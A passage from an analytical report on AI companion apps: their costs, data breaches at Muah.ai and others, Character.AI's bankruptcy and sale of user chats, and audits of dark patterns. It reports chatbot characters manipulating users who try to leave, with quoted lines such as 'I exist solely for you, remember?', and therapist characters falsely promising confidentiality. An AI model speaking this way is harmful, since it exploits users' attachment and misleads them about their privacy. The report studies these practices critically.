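replies a month. Suppose a server costs $1,500 and a rented reply a fifth of a cent, so that *N* is 750,000. A site with 150 subscribers who each receive 3,000 replies sends 450,000, and renting saves it $600. With 300 such subscribers, the server saves $300, provided that one machine can handle the busiest hour of the evening.

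Sacra also argues that permissiveness is part of these sites' appeal, since customers come for scenarios that larger companies filter out. A strict filter would therefore drive away some of Muah.ai's customers. Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024) reports that Muah.ai's stated policy was: "we don't actively censor or filter AI".

### Companion sites for sale

Some sellers also assemble the parts for the buyer. Several offer copies of Candy AI, a well-known companion site. Their sales pages are good evidence of what people can buy, but they don't reliably indicate how much buyers will earn.

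Suffescom Solutions' *Candy AI Chatbot Development Cost* (2025) quotes $5,000 to $20,000 for a customised copy. Dating Pro's *Candy AI Clone and White-Label AI Girlfriend Builder* offers a hosted site under the buyer's brand for $2,990 a year, although live AI chat, image generation and billing are still in development. The site runs in a browser, which avoids Apple's and Google's limits on sexual content, and includes payment processors that accept adult businesses. The buyer can also set how openly each companion discloses that it is an AI, "from fully transparent to in-character".

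In Dating Pro's sample calculation, 150 paying users bring in $2,250 a month and cost $225 in text and image generation, or $15 and $1.50 per user. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's rate of about $18.50 per thousand replies to long prompts, $1.50 would buy 81 replies a month, fewer than three a day. A seller who wants this margin has to use a much cheaper model, send it less of the conversation or limit the number of messages.

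The company also says that companion apps earned $82 million in the first half of 2025, with 89% going to the top 10% of apps, and it urges buyers to hurry. The small share left for the other apps is a good reason not to hurry. If about 337 apps were on the market, the lower 90% shared about $9 million, an average of about $5,000 a month each. Linky, one of the larger apps, took in $700,000 in a single month, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*.

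Scrile's *Candy AI Clone Script* describes most of the cheaper scripts as "just code bundles" that rarely include secure payments, monitoring, moderation or age checks. a16z's free kit has much the same gaps. Scrile sells a fuller, rival package, so it has a motive to say this. It also calls the customer's path from free chat to paid features "habit-forming" and considers that a smart business model.

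The cheapest offers are for people who want a companion of their own. For its *AI Companion Messenger*, Little Witch Workshop sells a $15 design brief that the buyer gives to an AI model, which then writes the program. The buyer pays the model's provider separately, typically $1 to $30 a month. The workshop has also announced a complete system for $69 and a $15 add-on with spontaneous messages and realistic typing delays.

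### The breach of September 2024

In September 2024, an intruder copied a database of Muah.ai's users and their prompts, then contacted the technology news site 404 Media. The site's article *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* made the theft public on 8 October.

Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether a leak includes their email address, added the data the same day. Its *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024) counts 1.9 million accounts and lists email addresses, AI prompts and sexual fetishes among the leaked data, but not passwords or payment details. It describes the prompts as requests for images, whereas 404 Media saw prompts for chatbots. Anyone could sign up for free, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of paying customers.

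The intruder told 404 Media that the site had looked poorly made, that finding weaknesses had not taken long, and that the site was "basically a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together". That description is plausible, since free software covers most of what Muah.ai sells, but in the quoted remarks the intruder does not identify the projects or the weakness. The fault could have been in a free component, in Muah.ai's own code or in the server's configuration.

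The content of the prompts is better established, because 404 Media examined them. Many were attempts to create chatbots that would role-play the sexual abuse of children, and many of the linked email addresses appeared to contain real names. In *Weekly Update 421*, Hunt, the founder of Have I Been Pwned, described an "enormous volume" of requests for child abuse material. Neither description gives a proportion, and a large share of the 1.9 million account holders may have asked for nothing illegal. According to Kotaku's *AI Companion Site Hacked, Data Reveals Users Trying To Simulate Child Abuse*, 404 Media and the intruder couldn't confirm whether the site had produced what these users requested.

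Han said he had noticed the intrusion a week earlier and that competitors in the "uncensored AI industry" had financed it. 404 Media asked for evidence and received none, and the intruder denied working in the industry. Han also said that moderators deleted all child-related chatbots from the site's public gallery of characters and from its Discord and Reddit forums. But 404 Media found that when two people posted on Discord about an apparently underage character, a moderator told them to "DM each other or something". The stolen prompts came from private use, which the moderation Han described did not cover.

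Muah.ai had promised customers "absolute privacy" and encrypted communication. Encrypted communication protects a message on its way to the server, which must then decrypt it so the language model can process it. A company can also encrypt its stored copies, but the site needs the key to use them, so an intruder who gains control of the site may get the key too. Even if Muah.ai made both promises sincerely, its database would be only as secure as its site.

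### Two leaks that needed no break-in

The security company UpGuard (2025) looked for computers exposing conversations to anyone who requested them. It studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs open-weight models and can make them available over a network. One of the program's web addresses, /slots, shows the text the model is processing. This address is meant for debugging, and the program's developers "strongly advise against enabling it" on a live system.

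In March 2025, UpGuard found about 400 llama.cpp servers open to the internet, 117 of which exposed their prompts. Most were harmless. Fifty displayed the same physics test question and 44 had no prompt. Three were running long erotic role-plays, each on a different model with 70 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers read the prompts on the two busiest of these servers once a minute for 24 hours and removed duplicates, which left 952 messages. To count the scenarios, they compared the first 100 characters of each message, where the character is usually described. They found 108 scenarios, five of which involved sex with fictional children aged 7 to 12. Both totals could be too low, because the method would miss prompts that appeared and disappeared between readings and would merge scenarios with the same opening words.

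Nobody knows who ran the servers. In WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025), UpGuard's research director, Greg Pollock, says they probably belonged to individuals and that the data included no usernames or personal information about the users. However, the prompts were in at least five languages, which suggests that several people used the servers, perhaps through a small site whose operator did not know that strangers could read the prompts.

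The second leak came from Imagime Interactive, a Hong Kong developer with paying customers that ran the apps Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. The company used Kafka, free software that passes streams of data between parts of a large system, and left its Kafka server open without a login. Researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found the open server on 28 August 2025. According to heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone*, it stayed open until mid-September, and both apps have since disappeared from the app stores.

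Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* reports a leak of 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 people, an average of about 100 messages per person. The server exposed IP addresses, which identify internet connections, but not names or email addresses.

It also revealed purchases, and some users had spent thousands of dollars on their companions, according to BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images*. Heyupnow's *Major data breach exposes sensitive information*, a less reliable second-hand account, gives a maximum of $18,000 and estimates the apps' total revenue at more than $1 million. If those figures are about right, the average user had brought in $2.50, and 56 people spending the maximum would have brought in the same total as all users combined. An app like this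 depends on a few very attached customers. Anyone who found this server could see how much they had paid.

### Faulty software and faulty setup

Llama.cpp and Kafka worked as their operators had configured them, but Ollama, another free program for running models at home, had a flaw in its code. VPNCentral's *Critical Ollama flaw can leak prompts, API keys, and server memory* describes an error in versions before 0.17.1 that let an outsider read parts of the computer's memory, including prompts and access keys. Operators who followed every instruction could still have been vulnerable until the developers released a corrected version, although a firewall would have blocked most outsiders.

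| Case | What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Muah.ai | An unidentified weakness gave an intruder the database | Muah.ai, by testing the site and storing prompts apart from email addresses |
| Llama.cpp servers | Operators left a debugging feature open to the internet | The operators, with a password or firewall |
| Chattee and GiMe Chat | Imagime ran Kafka without a login | Imagime |
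| Ollama | The program's code contained an error | The developers, and afterwards any operator who was slow to update |

The llama.cpp developers could arguably have done more than print a warning. About 30% of the servers UpGuard found were showing their prompts, so many operators either hadn't read the advice or hadn't understood it. Requiring a password to view prompts over the internet would protect those operators' users too. The developers might answer that they give the program away, and that hobbyists testing physics questions don't need a password. That is reasonable for hobbyists, but someone who charges for intimate conversations has a duty to read the documentation.

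A small operator earning $2,250 a month, as in Dating Pro's example, can hardly employ a security specialist. But apps with larger audiences are not necessarily better protected. SecurityBrief UK's *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* (2026) reports on 17 Android companion apps with more than 150 million users between them. The security firm Oversecured found a possible route to stored conversations in ten. Oversecured's *That AI you confide in may be an open book* describes many companion apps as "wrappers" around another company's model.

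A companion site that is a wrapper could also expose its customers through a careless supplier, even if its own server were secure. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (October 2026) reported that 302.ai, which gives customers access to many AI services, had left 17.6 million files open, including over 144,000 chat logs. Cybernews found no confirmed malicious access.

### Why these conversations are so harmful to lose

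People tell AI companions things they tell nobody else. Claire Boine, a legal researcher who studies companion apps, told WIRED that an emotional bond with a chatbot makes people more likely to disclose intimate information. The bond that keeps customers paying therefore also makes a leak of the database more dangerous. Adam Dodge, who founded an organisation against technology-enabled abuse, called a leak of such secrets "the Everest of privacy violations" and warned that criminals could use them for sexual blackmail.

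This risk appeared at Muah.ai within days. By 11 October 2024, Malwarebytes was citing reports of extortion attempts, though it didn't yet know whether the blackmailers had read the prompts or only had the addresses. In 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*, the reporter who broke the story describes getting an unusual number of messages from people who wanted the data or asked him to look up particular people in it. Have I Been Pwned hides the breach from public searches for this reason, so only the verified owner of an address can check whether it was included.

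Customers can't make exposed prompts private again the way they can replace a stolen password or bank card. The prompts are also easy to misread, because a request for a dark story looks much like a statement of desire when read out of context. An email address in the database doesn't prove that its owner wrote the prompts, since some people sign up with an address that isn't theirs. Some of Muah.ai's prompts were serious enough to concern the police, but an extortionist can just as easily threaten someone who wrote an ordinary adult fantasy.

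The harm from a breach depends more on whether the data identifies people than on how much is leaked. Chattee and GiMe Chat leaked 43 million messages without names or email addresses, while Muah.ai leaked prompts with email addresses attached. A photograph or a mention of an employer can still identify someone, but an operator can make identification much harder by keeping account details in a separate database with its own access key. It can also delete old conversations, though this is less attractive commercially because Muah.ai charged its highest price for the longest memory.

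Similar sites have continued to lose the same kinds of data. Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach* reports that a breach in April 2026 exposed more than 100,000 users. My Lovely AI had linked nearly 70,000 explicit prompts to individual accounts, according to Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users*. Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach* lists another 144,000 email addresses and prompts for adult images.

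Customers can also lose control of their conversations without a breach. Character.AI's buyer will receive the chat histories of its adult users if the court approves the sale, according to *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026).

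## Character.AI: high costs, a switch to open-weight models, and bankruptcy

Character.AI had a mass audience, unlike small sites such as Muah.ai, but still couldn't cover the cost of its conversations. Former Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, which lets a business keep running under court supervision while it deals with its debts or finds a buyer. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that their subscriptions were still active but that it would close the platform if nobody offered to keep it going.

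The next day Colin Adams, the chief executive, filed a sworn declaration about the company's finances. Adams also works for the firm the company had proposed as its financial adviser. He wanted the court to approve a sale within weeks, which gave him a motive to stress how bad the finances were. But lying in a sworn declaration is a crime, and creditors can challenge the figures, so the declaration is better evidence than the press releases in which most companion companies report their income.

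### Two hours a day at a loss

The platform had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it, according to the account of the declaration by Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. a16z gave the same average when it invested in 2023, so Character.AI had kept the engagement that attracted its investors. Its revenue was also growing and its computing costs were falling, but the two never met:

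| Period | Computing, average per month | Income in a single month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | Subscriptions $0.6 million (January) |
| 2025 | $10 million | Advertising $0.5 million (July, its first full month) |
| January–August 2026 | $7.0 million | Subscriptions $2.8 million, advertising $2.5 million (August) |

The computing figures come from 404 Media's reporting on the declaration, which the news site Bot Mutiny summarises in *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The last figure is the monthly average of the $56.1 million the company spent over eight months. The company took in $5.3 million in August, its highest monthly total. It was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

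Rijo puts computing at 45% of costs. If that share covers the same eight months, the company spent about $125 million. Salaries and benefits were $19.7 million of this, which leaves roughly $49 million for everything except computing and staff, including lawyers and marketing. Adams blamed the bankruptcy partly on lawsuits and regulators. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company itself said the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. The figures support this. Computing and staff alone averaged about $9.5 million a month in 2026, so even without legal costs the company would have lost over $4 million in its best month.

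### How many people paid

Character.AI charged $9.99 a month for extras such as voice calls with characters, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. At that price, the peak subscription revenue implies

$2,800,000 ÷ $9.99 ≈ 280,000 payers.

An estimated 2.3% of users, or one in 43, were paying at the subscription peak, based on the 12 million users in the declaration. PYMNTS reported 20 million monthly users for February 2025, which would make the share 1.4%, but that was eighteen months before the peak, and the declaration's figure is closer in time. If the company reports revenue after a 30% app store fee, each payer brings in $6.99, and the estimate rises to about 400,000 payers, or 3.3%. Discounts for paying yearly would raise it further. Rijo reported about 139,000 subscribers in December 2024, so the number had probably at least doubled by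 the peak.

The sums are easier to follow for a group of 43 monthly users, one of whom subscribes. The table combines August's income with the average costs for January to August:

| For every 43 monthly users | Dollars per month |
|---|---|
| One subscription | +10 |
| Advertising | +9 |
| Computing | −25 |
| Salaries and benefits | −9 |
| Left for all other costs | −15 |

The subscriber pays enough to cover their own computing and that of about 16 other people, but not that of the other 26. To break even in August with the same costs and advertising income, the company would have needed about 1.1 million subscribers, more than 9% of its users.

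Advertising brought in about 21 cents per monthly user in August, while computing cost about 58 cents. On these averages, longer conversations with free users increased the loss, because adverts didn't cover the cost of the replies. The gap between advertising income and the cost of replies was probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because part of the computing bill paid for training models, which costs the same however much people chat. To close the gap, Character.AI tried showing more adverts per conversation, pushing free users to subscribe, and making each reply cheaper.

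Koebler sees the bankruptcy as an early sign of an AI bubble bursting and argues that other AI companies have similar costs but can raise more money or draw on other businesses. That may be true of some, but the bankruptcy is weaker evidence about companion apps. Chai's reported revenue works out at over $8 million a month, which suggests that a companion app with far fewer employees than Character.AI can bring in much more money, though it doesn't prove that Chai makes a profit.

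### Other companies' models

Character.AI began mainly as a model developer that also ran a chat site. Its stated mission was to "bring personalized superintelligence to everyone on Earth". Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google in 2024. After they and other technical leaders left, the company stopped building its own models. "We are no longer doing that," Karandeep Anand, then its chief executive, told WIRED, as Futurism reported. Anand said the company relied more than ever on open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, and had found "clarity and focus" as an entertainment business.

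Adams described the same change as a way to save money. The company moved the work of generating replies to cheaper processors, and it began "post-training open-weight models rather than developing proprietary foundation models". Post-training includes fine-tuning, and here it gave borrowed models the manner that suits role-play. If the monthly computing bill is

*B* = *F* + *cn*,

where *F* is the cost of training, *c* the cost of a reply and *n* the number of replies, then open-weight models cut *F*, because another company has already paid for the expensive part. Cheaper processors cut *c*. Neither stops the bill from growing with *n*, and people who spend two hours a day with a chatbot receive a great many replies.

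The total bill fell by about half between 2024 and 2026, but the number of users seems to have fallen too, so a good part of the saving could have come from losing users instead of from cheaper models. Computing cost about 50 cents per user per month in 2025, when there were 20 million monthly users, and 58 cents in 2026, when there were 12 million. The two user counts come from different sources and may measure different things, and the users who remained may have been the heaviest ones.

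For the users who stayed, a different model now generated the characters' lines. The change was more gradual than Replika's, but 404 Media described the app as "lobotomized," the same word a Replika user had used in 2023.

### Adverts, purchases and a comparison with MiniMax

Character.AI launched in-app advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Advertising income grew fivefold in thirteen months, helped by a new revenue-sharing deal with a large advertising company in March 2026. Subscriptions and adverts account for all of the $5.3 million earned in August, so in-app purchases must have earned very little, unless the company counts them as subscriptions.

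404 Media called the changes to the product "what AI enshittification looks like". The writer Cory Doctorow coined the word to describe services that attract people with a good product and then make it worse to extract more money from them. It fits the order of events, though Character.AI was trying to reduce its losses, not to profit from captive customers. The figures don't show how many people left because of adverts or duller replies. The company was also closing open-ended chat to teenagers at the time, which would have reduced the audience even if the app had been improving.

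The users who stayed brought in more revenue each. PYMNTS reported in 2025 that Character.AI had revenue of about $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month, which is roughly 12 cents per monthly user. By August 2026, monthly revenue per user was 44 cents.

MiniMax's income from Talkie and Xingye in the first nine months of 2025 works out at about 10 cents per user per month. Character.AI earned about four times as much per user in August 2026 and still went bankrupt. One difference is that MiniMax develops and releases open-weight models, and can spread the development cost across its companion apps, its video generator and its other customers. Character.AI had only one product to pay for its models, and after it stopped developing them, it still had to pay for every reply.

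MiniMax's accounts cover the whole company and don't show what Talkie and Xingye cost to run, so the apps may lose money too. If they do, MiniMax can cover the loss for a while with money from investors and other products. Character.AI had no other products, and Adams said lawsuits and regulators had frightened off investors. Many employees also left because, in the company's words, they "began questioning Character's long-term viability".

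### The Garcia case

The best known of the lawsuits concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024. He had formed a romantic and sexual relationship with a character on the platform. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In Senate testimony in September 2025, Garcia (2025) said that chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed him in his last months, and that the company had designed them to seem human, gain trust and keep children "endlessly engaged".

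These are a mother's allegations, and no court decided whether they were true. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss the case before anyone presented evidence. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy.

The company's main defence was that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's right to receive speech, and that a court would violate this right by punishing a company for a chatbot's words. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that point to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also let the product defect claims continue, as far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in the conversations. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional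 distress and allowed most of the others to go forward.

The free speech question is hard. Novels and songs also affect vulnerable people, and courts have usually refused to hold their authors responsible for a reader's death. If companies had to pay for every harmful line, they would probably restrict fiction for adults as well. On the other hand, nobody at Character.AI wrote the character's replies or meant to express anything by them. Garcia could also object to features that aren't speech, such as the lack of an effective age check, since a company can add one without censoring anything.

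In June 2025 the company asked for permission to appeal immediately. According to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025), it called the question a "novel legal issue" that could affect millions of Americans' access to information. No higher court resolved it. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and several others from families who accused the platform of driving teenagers to self-harm or suicide. Settlements don't decide who was right, so the May 2025 order remains one trial judge's early view, which other judges may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

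### Closing the chats to minors, and the states' lawsuits

In October 2025, before the settlements, the company began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18, and over the following months it ended their access altogether. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors'. The decision was costly for a platform so popular with teenagers, and it came late, after years of selling subscriptions to a young audience. Adams doesn't say whether his figures of 12 million monthly users and two hours a day date from before or after the change.

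The settlements with families did not bind the states. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants alongside the company, so the founders could remain in the case even after the company has sold everything it owns. Pennsylvania has also sued, and the claims in both cases are still allegations.

Bankruptcy makes such claims harder to collect on. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. The buyer would then get the app without the old lawsuits, and everyone the company owes would have to share the proceeds of the sale.

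### The auction

Disney made the opening offer, bidding $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims. The offer didn't include the app. A year earlier, Disney had sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney characters. Adams disclosed that Disney had also hired Character.AI's previous chief executive before the bankruptcy filing. Courts normally look closely at deals with such connections, because a manager with a new employer may not seek the best price for the old one.

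Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November, made the offer for the app. The next day, Character.AI chose the $10 million bid as the starting point for the auction and tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. Judge Brendan Shannon accepted the bid on condition that the company name the people behind it, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

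After the auction on 1 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform, the brand and the AI models. The announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), puts the winning bid at "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for the original $20 million. Immersive Holdings can buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through.

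The platform's price of $32 million is about half of what it would earn in a year at August's rate. In 2025, PYMNTS calculated that the 2023 valuation of $1 billion would be 33 times the company's yearly revenue. Even the new price may be too high, because at the current rate of loss the new owner would lose another $32 million within four months. The owner will have to spend less on each conversation, find more subscribers or show more adverts. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to its safety and privacy standards, but those also cost money to maintain.

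The court still has to approve both sales. It moved the hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December. If it approves the sales, the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

### Who gets the conversations

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia, including those of Kentucky and Pennsylvania, object to the sale. They say it covers more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belong to users registered as minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that, by their account, the records link each chat to a user's profile and include sexually explicit chats, as well as chats in which people, including minors, confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. They say the data also includes risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. An owner with bad intentions could use these scores to find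 the most troubled people on the platform.

The company argues that its privacy policy already allows it to transfer this information, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and drew attention to what the characters had told people. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) quotes one character that offered "a safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without permission. In a test by two consumer groups, a therapist character wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

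A language model writes lines like these because therapists say such things, and it does so without information about the company's contracts. Most users have no reason to know that. The company could have fixed the problem with a filter that detects questions about privacy and answers them with the actual policy. If it lets a character reassure people and then relies on the small print, it benefits from a promise it never intended to keep.

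The first terms for the sale did little to address these concerns. The 48-page standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions the states had set in October, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The original $10 million deal depended on a court order to transfer the chats without asking users for consent again, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). That deal also placed no privacy limits on the buyer, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

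The objections have had some effect. At the end of October the judge only encouraged the company to consider a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect customers. By 30 November the court had ordered one, according to North Carolina's attorney general, whose statement appears in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). When the company announced the auction result, it said the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

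This is a real concession, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18, and a child who entered a false birth date may still count as an adult. It also doesn't settle Jones's broader objection that the company may have built its models from data it had no right to collect. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company made them. Deleting a teenager's account won't remove what a model has already learned from their conversations, and a16z reported in 2023 that Character.AI used people's chats to improve its model. The company has since moved to other developers' models, so it is unclear how much of that training survives in the current ones.

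Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says that the new owner will run the platform and that the records have to move so users can keep their characters and chat histories. This is the best argument for the transfer. Many Soulmate users mourned when that app closed, and people who have spent two hours a day with a character for years would probably take a shutdown just as hard. A strict ban on moving the chats could be worse for them than the sale.

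But the argument covers only people who still use the app. Without the minors' accounts, about 19 million American accounts remain, while the platform has only 12 million monthly users worldwide. Even if all of those users were American, about 7 million accounts would belong to people who don't open the app in a typical month and have no ongoing conversation to protect. The court could let active users choose whether to transfer their chats to the new owner and order the company to delete the rest. The company shouldn't hand over a former user's secrets without asking, even if the buyer objects that dormant users sometimes return and that old conversations are useful for training.

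Users can also export their data or delete their accounts themselves. But the company posted the instructions on its own blog, which someone who left the platform two years ago is unlikely to read.

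## Audits of companion apps: payment prompts and replies to users who leave

Researchers have to use companion apps to find out how the apps prompt users to pay and how their characters reply to someone who wants to leave. Rauh and colleagues did this in November 2025 with Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They started with a list of more than 130 apps, kept those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise the characters, and chose the five with the most users.

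### One scripted customer, five apps

One researcher acted as a customer, following a script on a factory-reset phone and recording the screen. In the first stage, they opened an account and created a character. The second stage covered everything available before paying, including the memory, voice and image features, the settings and any shops or games. In the third, they bought a little in-app currency and then a subscription, tried the paid features and went through the steps for cancelling. They also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it would send.

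The team then searched the recordings for dark patterns, which they defined as interfaces that manipulate the user's information or choices to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended it. Two people separately annotated the second and third stages of each app, then compared and merged their notes.

| App | Information patterns | Choice patterns | Other dark patterns | Signs of human-like design |
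|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 171 |

The information patterns include missing prices, late disclosures and false claims, such as that a character has "infinite" memory. More than half of the choice patterns presented options unequally, typically with a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. Four of the five apps did not clearly explain how to unsubscribe.

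Many payment prompts appeared just when the user wanted something. Paradot showed a message that the character was forming memories, but when the researcher tapped to read them, an offer to upgrade appeared. Linky puts its daily gift of free currency on the subscription screen, so users see the offers each time they collect it. It also has a card game in which users spend in-app currency on randomly drawn cards, some rarer than others, which Rauh and colleagues call an explicit gambling mechanism. In Paradot's customisation menu, white skin tones cost more than any others.

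Other prompts draw on the user's relationship with the companion. Replika shows the companion in the background of its subscription screens. If Tom's app did the same, he would see Ines on the screen while declining to subscribe. Replika's companion also responds warmly when the user buys things for it. Replika, Linky and Paradot assign levels to the relationship, and certain actions raise the level and unlock features such as more "intimacy".

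The most common signs of human-like design were claims that the character had feelings, desires or bodily states. The next most common were claims that it could act in the physical world. Replika's companion keeps a diary of what it supposedly did while the user was away. Characters also mentioned a bond with the user very soon after the first messages.

Near the end, the researcher told each character they would unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character said "Wait, please don't go!" and that it would miss the user deeply. Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's made the user feel slightly guilty but then walked away, and Paradot's sent a portrait with a blank expression and no words.

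The audit covers only a new customer's first days, so it can't show how the apps treat someone who has been attached to a character for a year. The scripted user described himself as male and chose to talk to women, and other customers may see different things. Many of the annotations were judgement calls. They disputed, for example, whether a picture of a brain is too human-like a symbol for a memory feature, and after discussion the annotators still disagreed about 11 of the 89 "other" patterns.

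The totals are a poor way to rank the apps because a small close button counts as much as a gambling game. The audit also had no comparison group. Many games and fitness apps have daily rewards and oversized subscription buttons, and only a similar audit of those apps could show whether companion apps have more of them. The prompts that use the companion itself are more distinctive, since a fitness app has no companion character to show on its payment screen.

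### Twelve hundred goodbyes

One reply from each app is too little to measure how often characters try to keep users from leaving, but *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* has a much larger sample. Its lead researcher, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, also led the study of Replika's 2023 update. The team first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found that nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps did. Unlike closing the window, saying goodbye gives the app a chance to respond before the user leaves.

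The team then collected 200 farewells from each of six apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". It exchanged four pairs of messages with a character, and then the researchers sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", chosen at random from a prepared list. They started a fresh conversation or account each time so the app couldn't draw on earlier ones. Two people judged each reply and almost always agreed.

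| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps and excludes Flourish, a wellbeing app, which would lower it to 31%. The paper's general discussion gives the figure as "nearly half", which is too high either way. The characters sent these replies after only a few messages, so the replies were probably their ordinary behaviour and not a response to a long relationship. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas says the number was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated".

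The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six kinds. The most common suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the character, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

### How much longer people stayed

To test whether such replies work, the team gave 1,161 paid participants a 15-minute chat with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes.

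A separate experiment measured the cost to the company. In it, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app, read one of the same five manipulative replies or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the audit with both experiments:

| Kind of reply | Key words in the test message | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intent to quit (out of 100) |
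|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain goodbye | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Something to miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

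The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. The sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up another 3% and was not included in the experiments.

All five replies kept people longer than a plain goodbye. The abstract reports an increase of "up to 14x", which is for the number of messages people sent after the reply that promised one more thing. That increase is large for a single sentence but small in absolute terms. The average rose from about a quarter of a message to between three and four, of about five words each, and the time people stayed rose from 16 seconds to a little over a minute and a half.

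The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back at least once, and in three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% were polite about it. After Jessie grabbed one participant by the arm, they offered to talk again after 8 p.m. Another answered her plea that she existed only for them with "you're going to stop existing lol".

A weakness of the comparison is that the neutral reply closes the conversation, while the others give the user something to answer. A participant who wanted to hear Jessie's "one more thing" had to write back to get it. An extra group that received a friendly question, such as what they were having for dinner, would separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving the conversation open.

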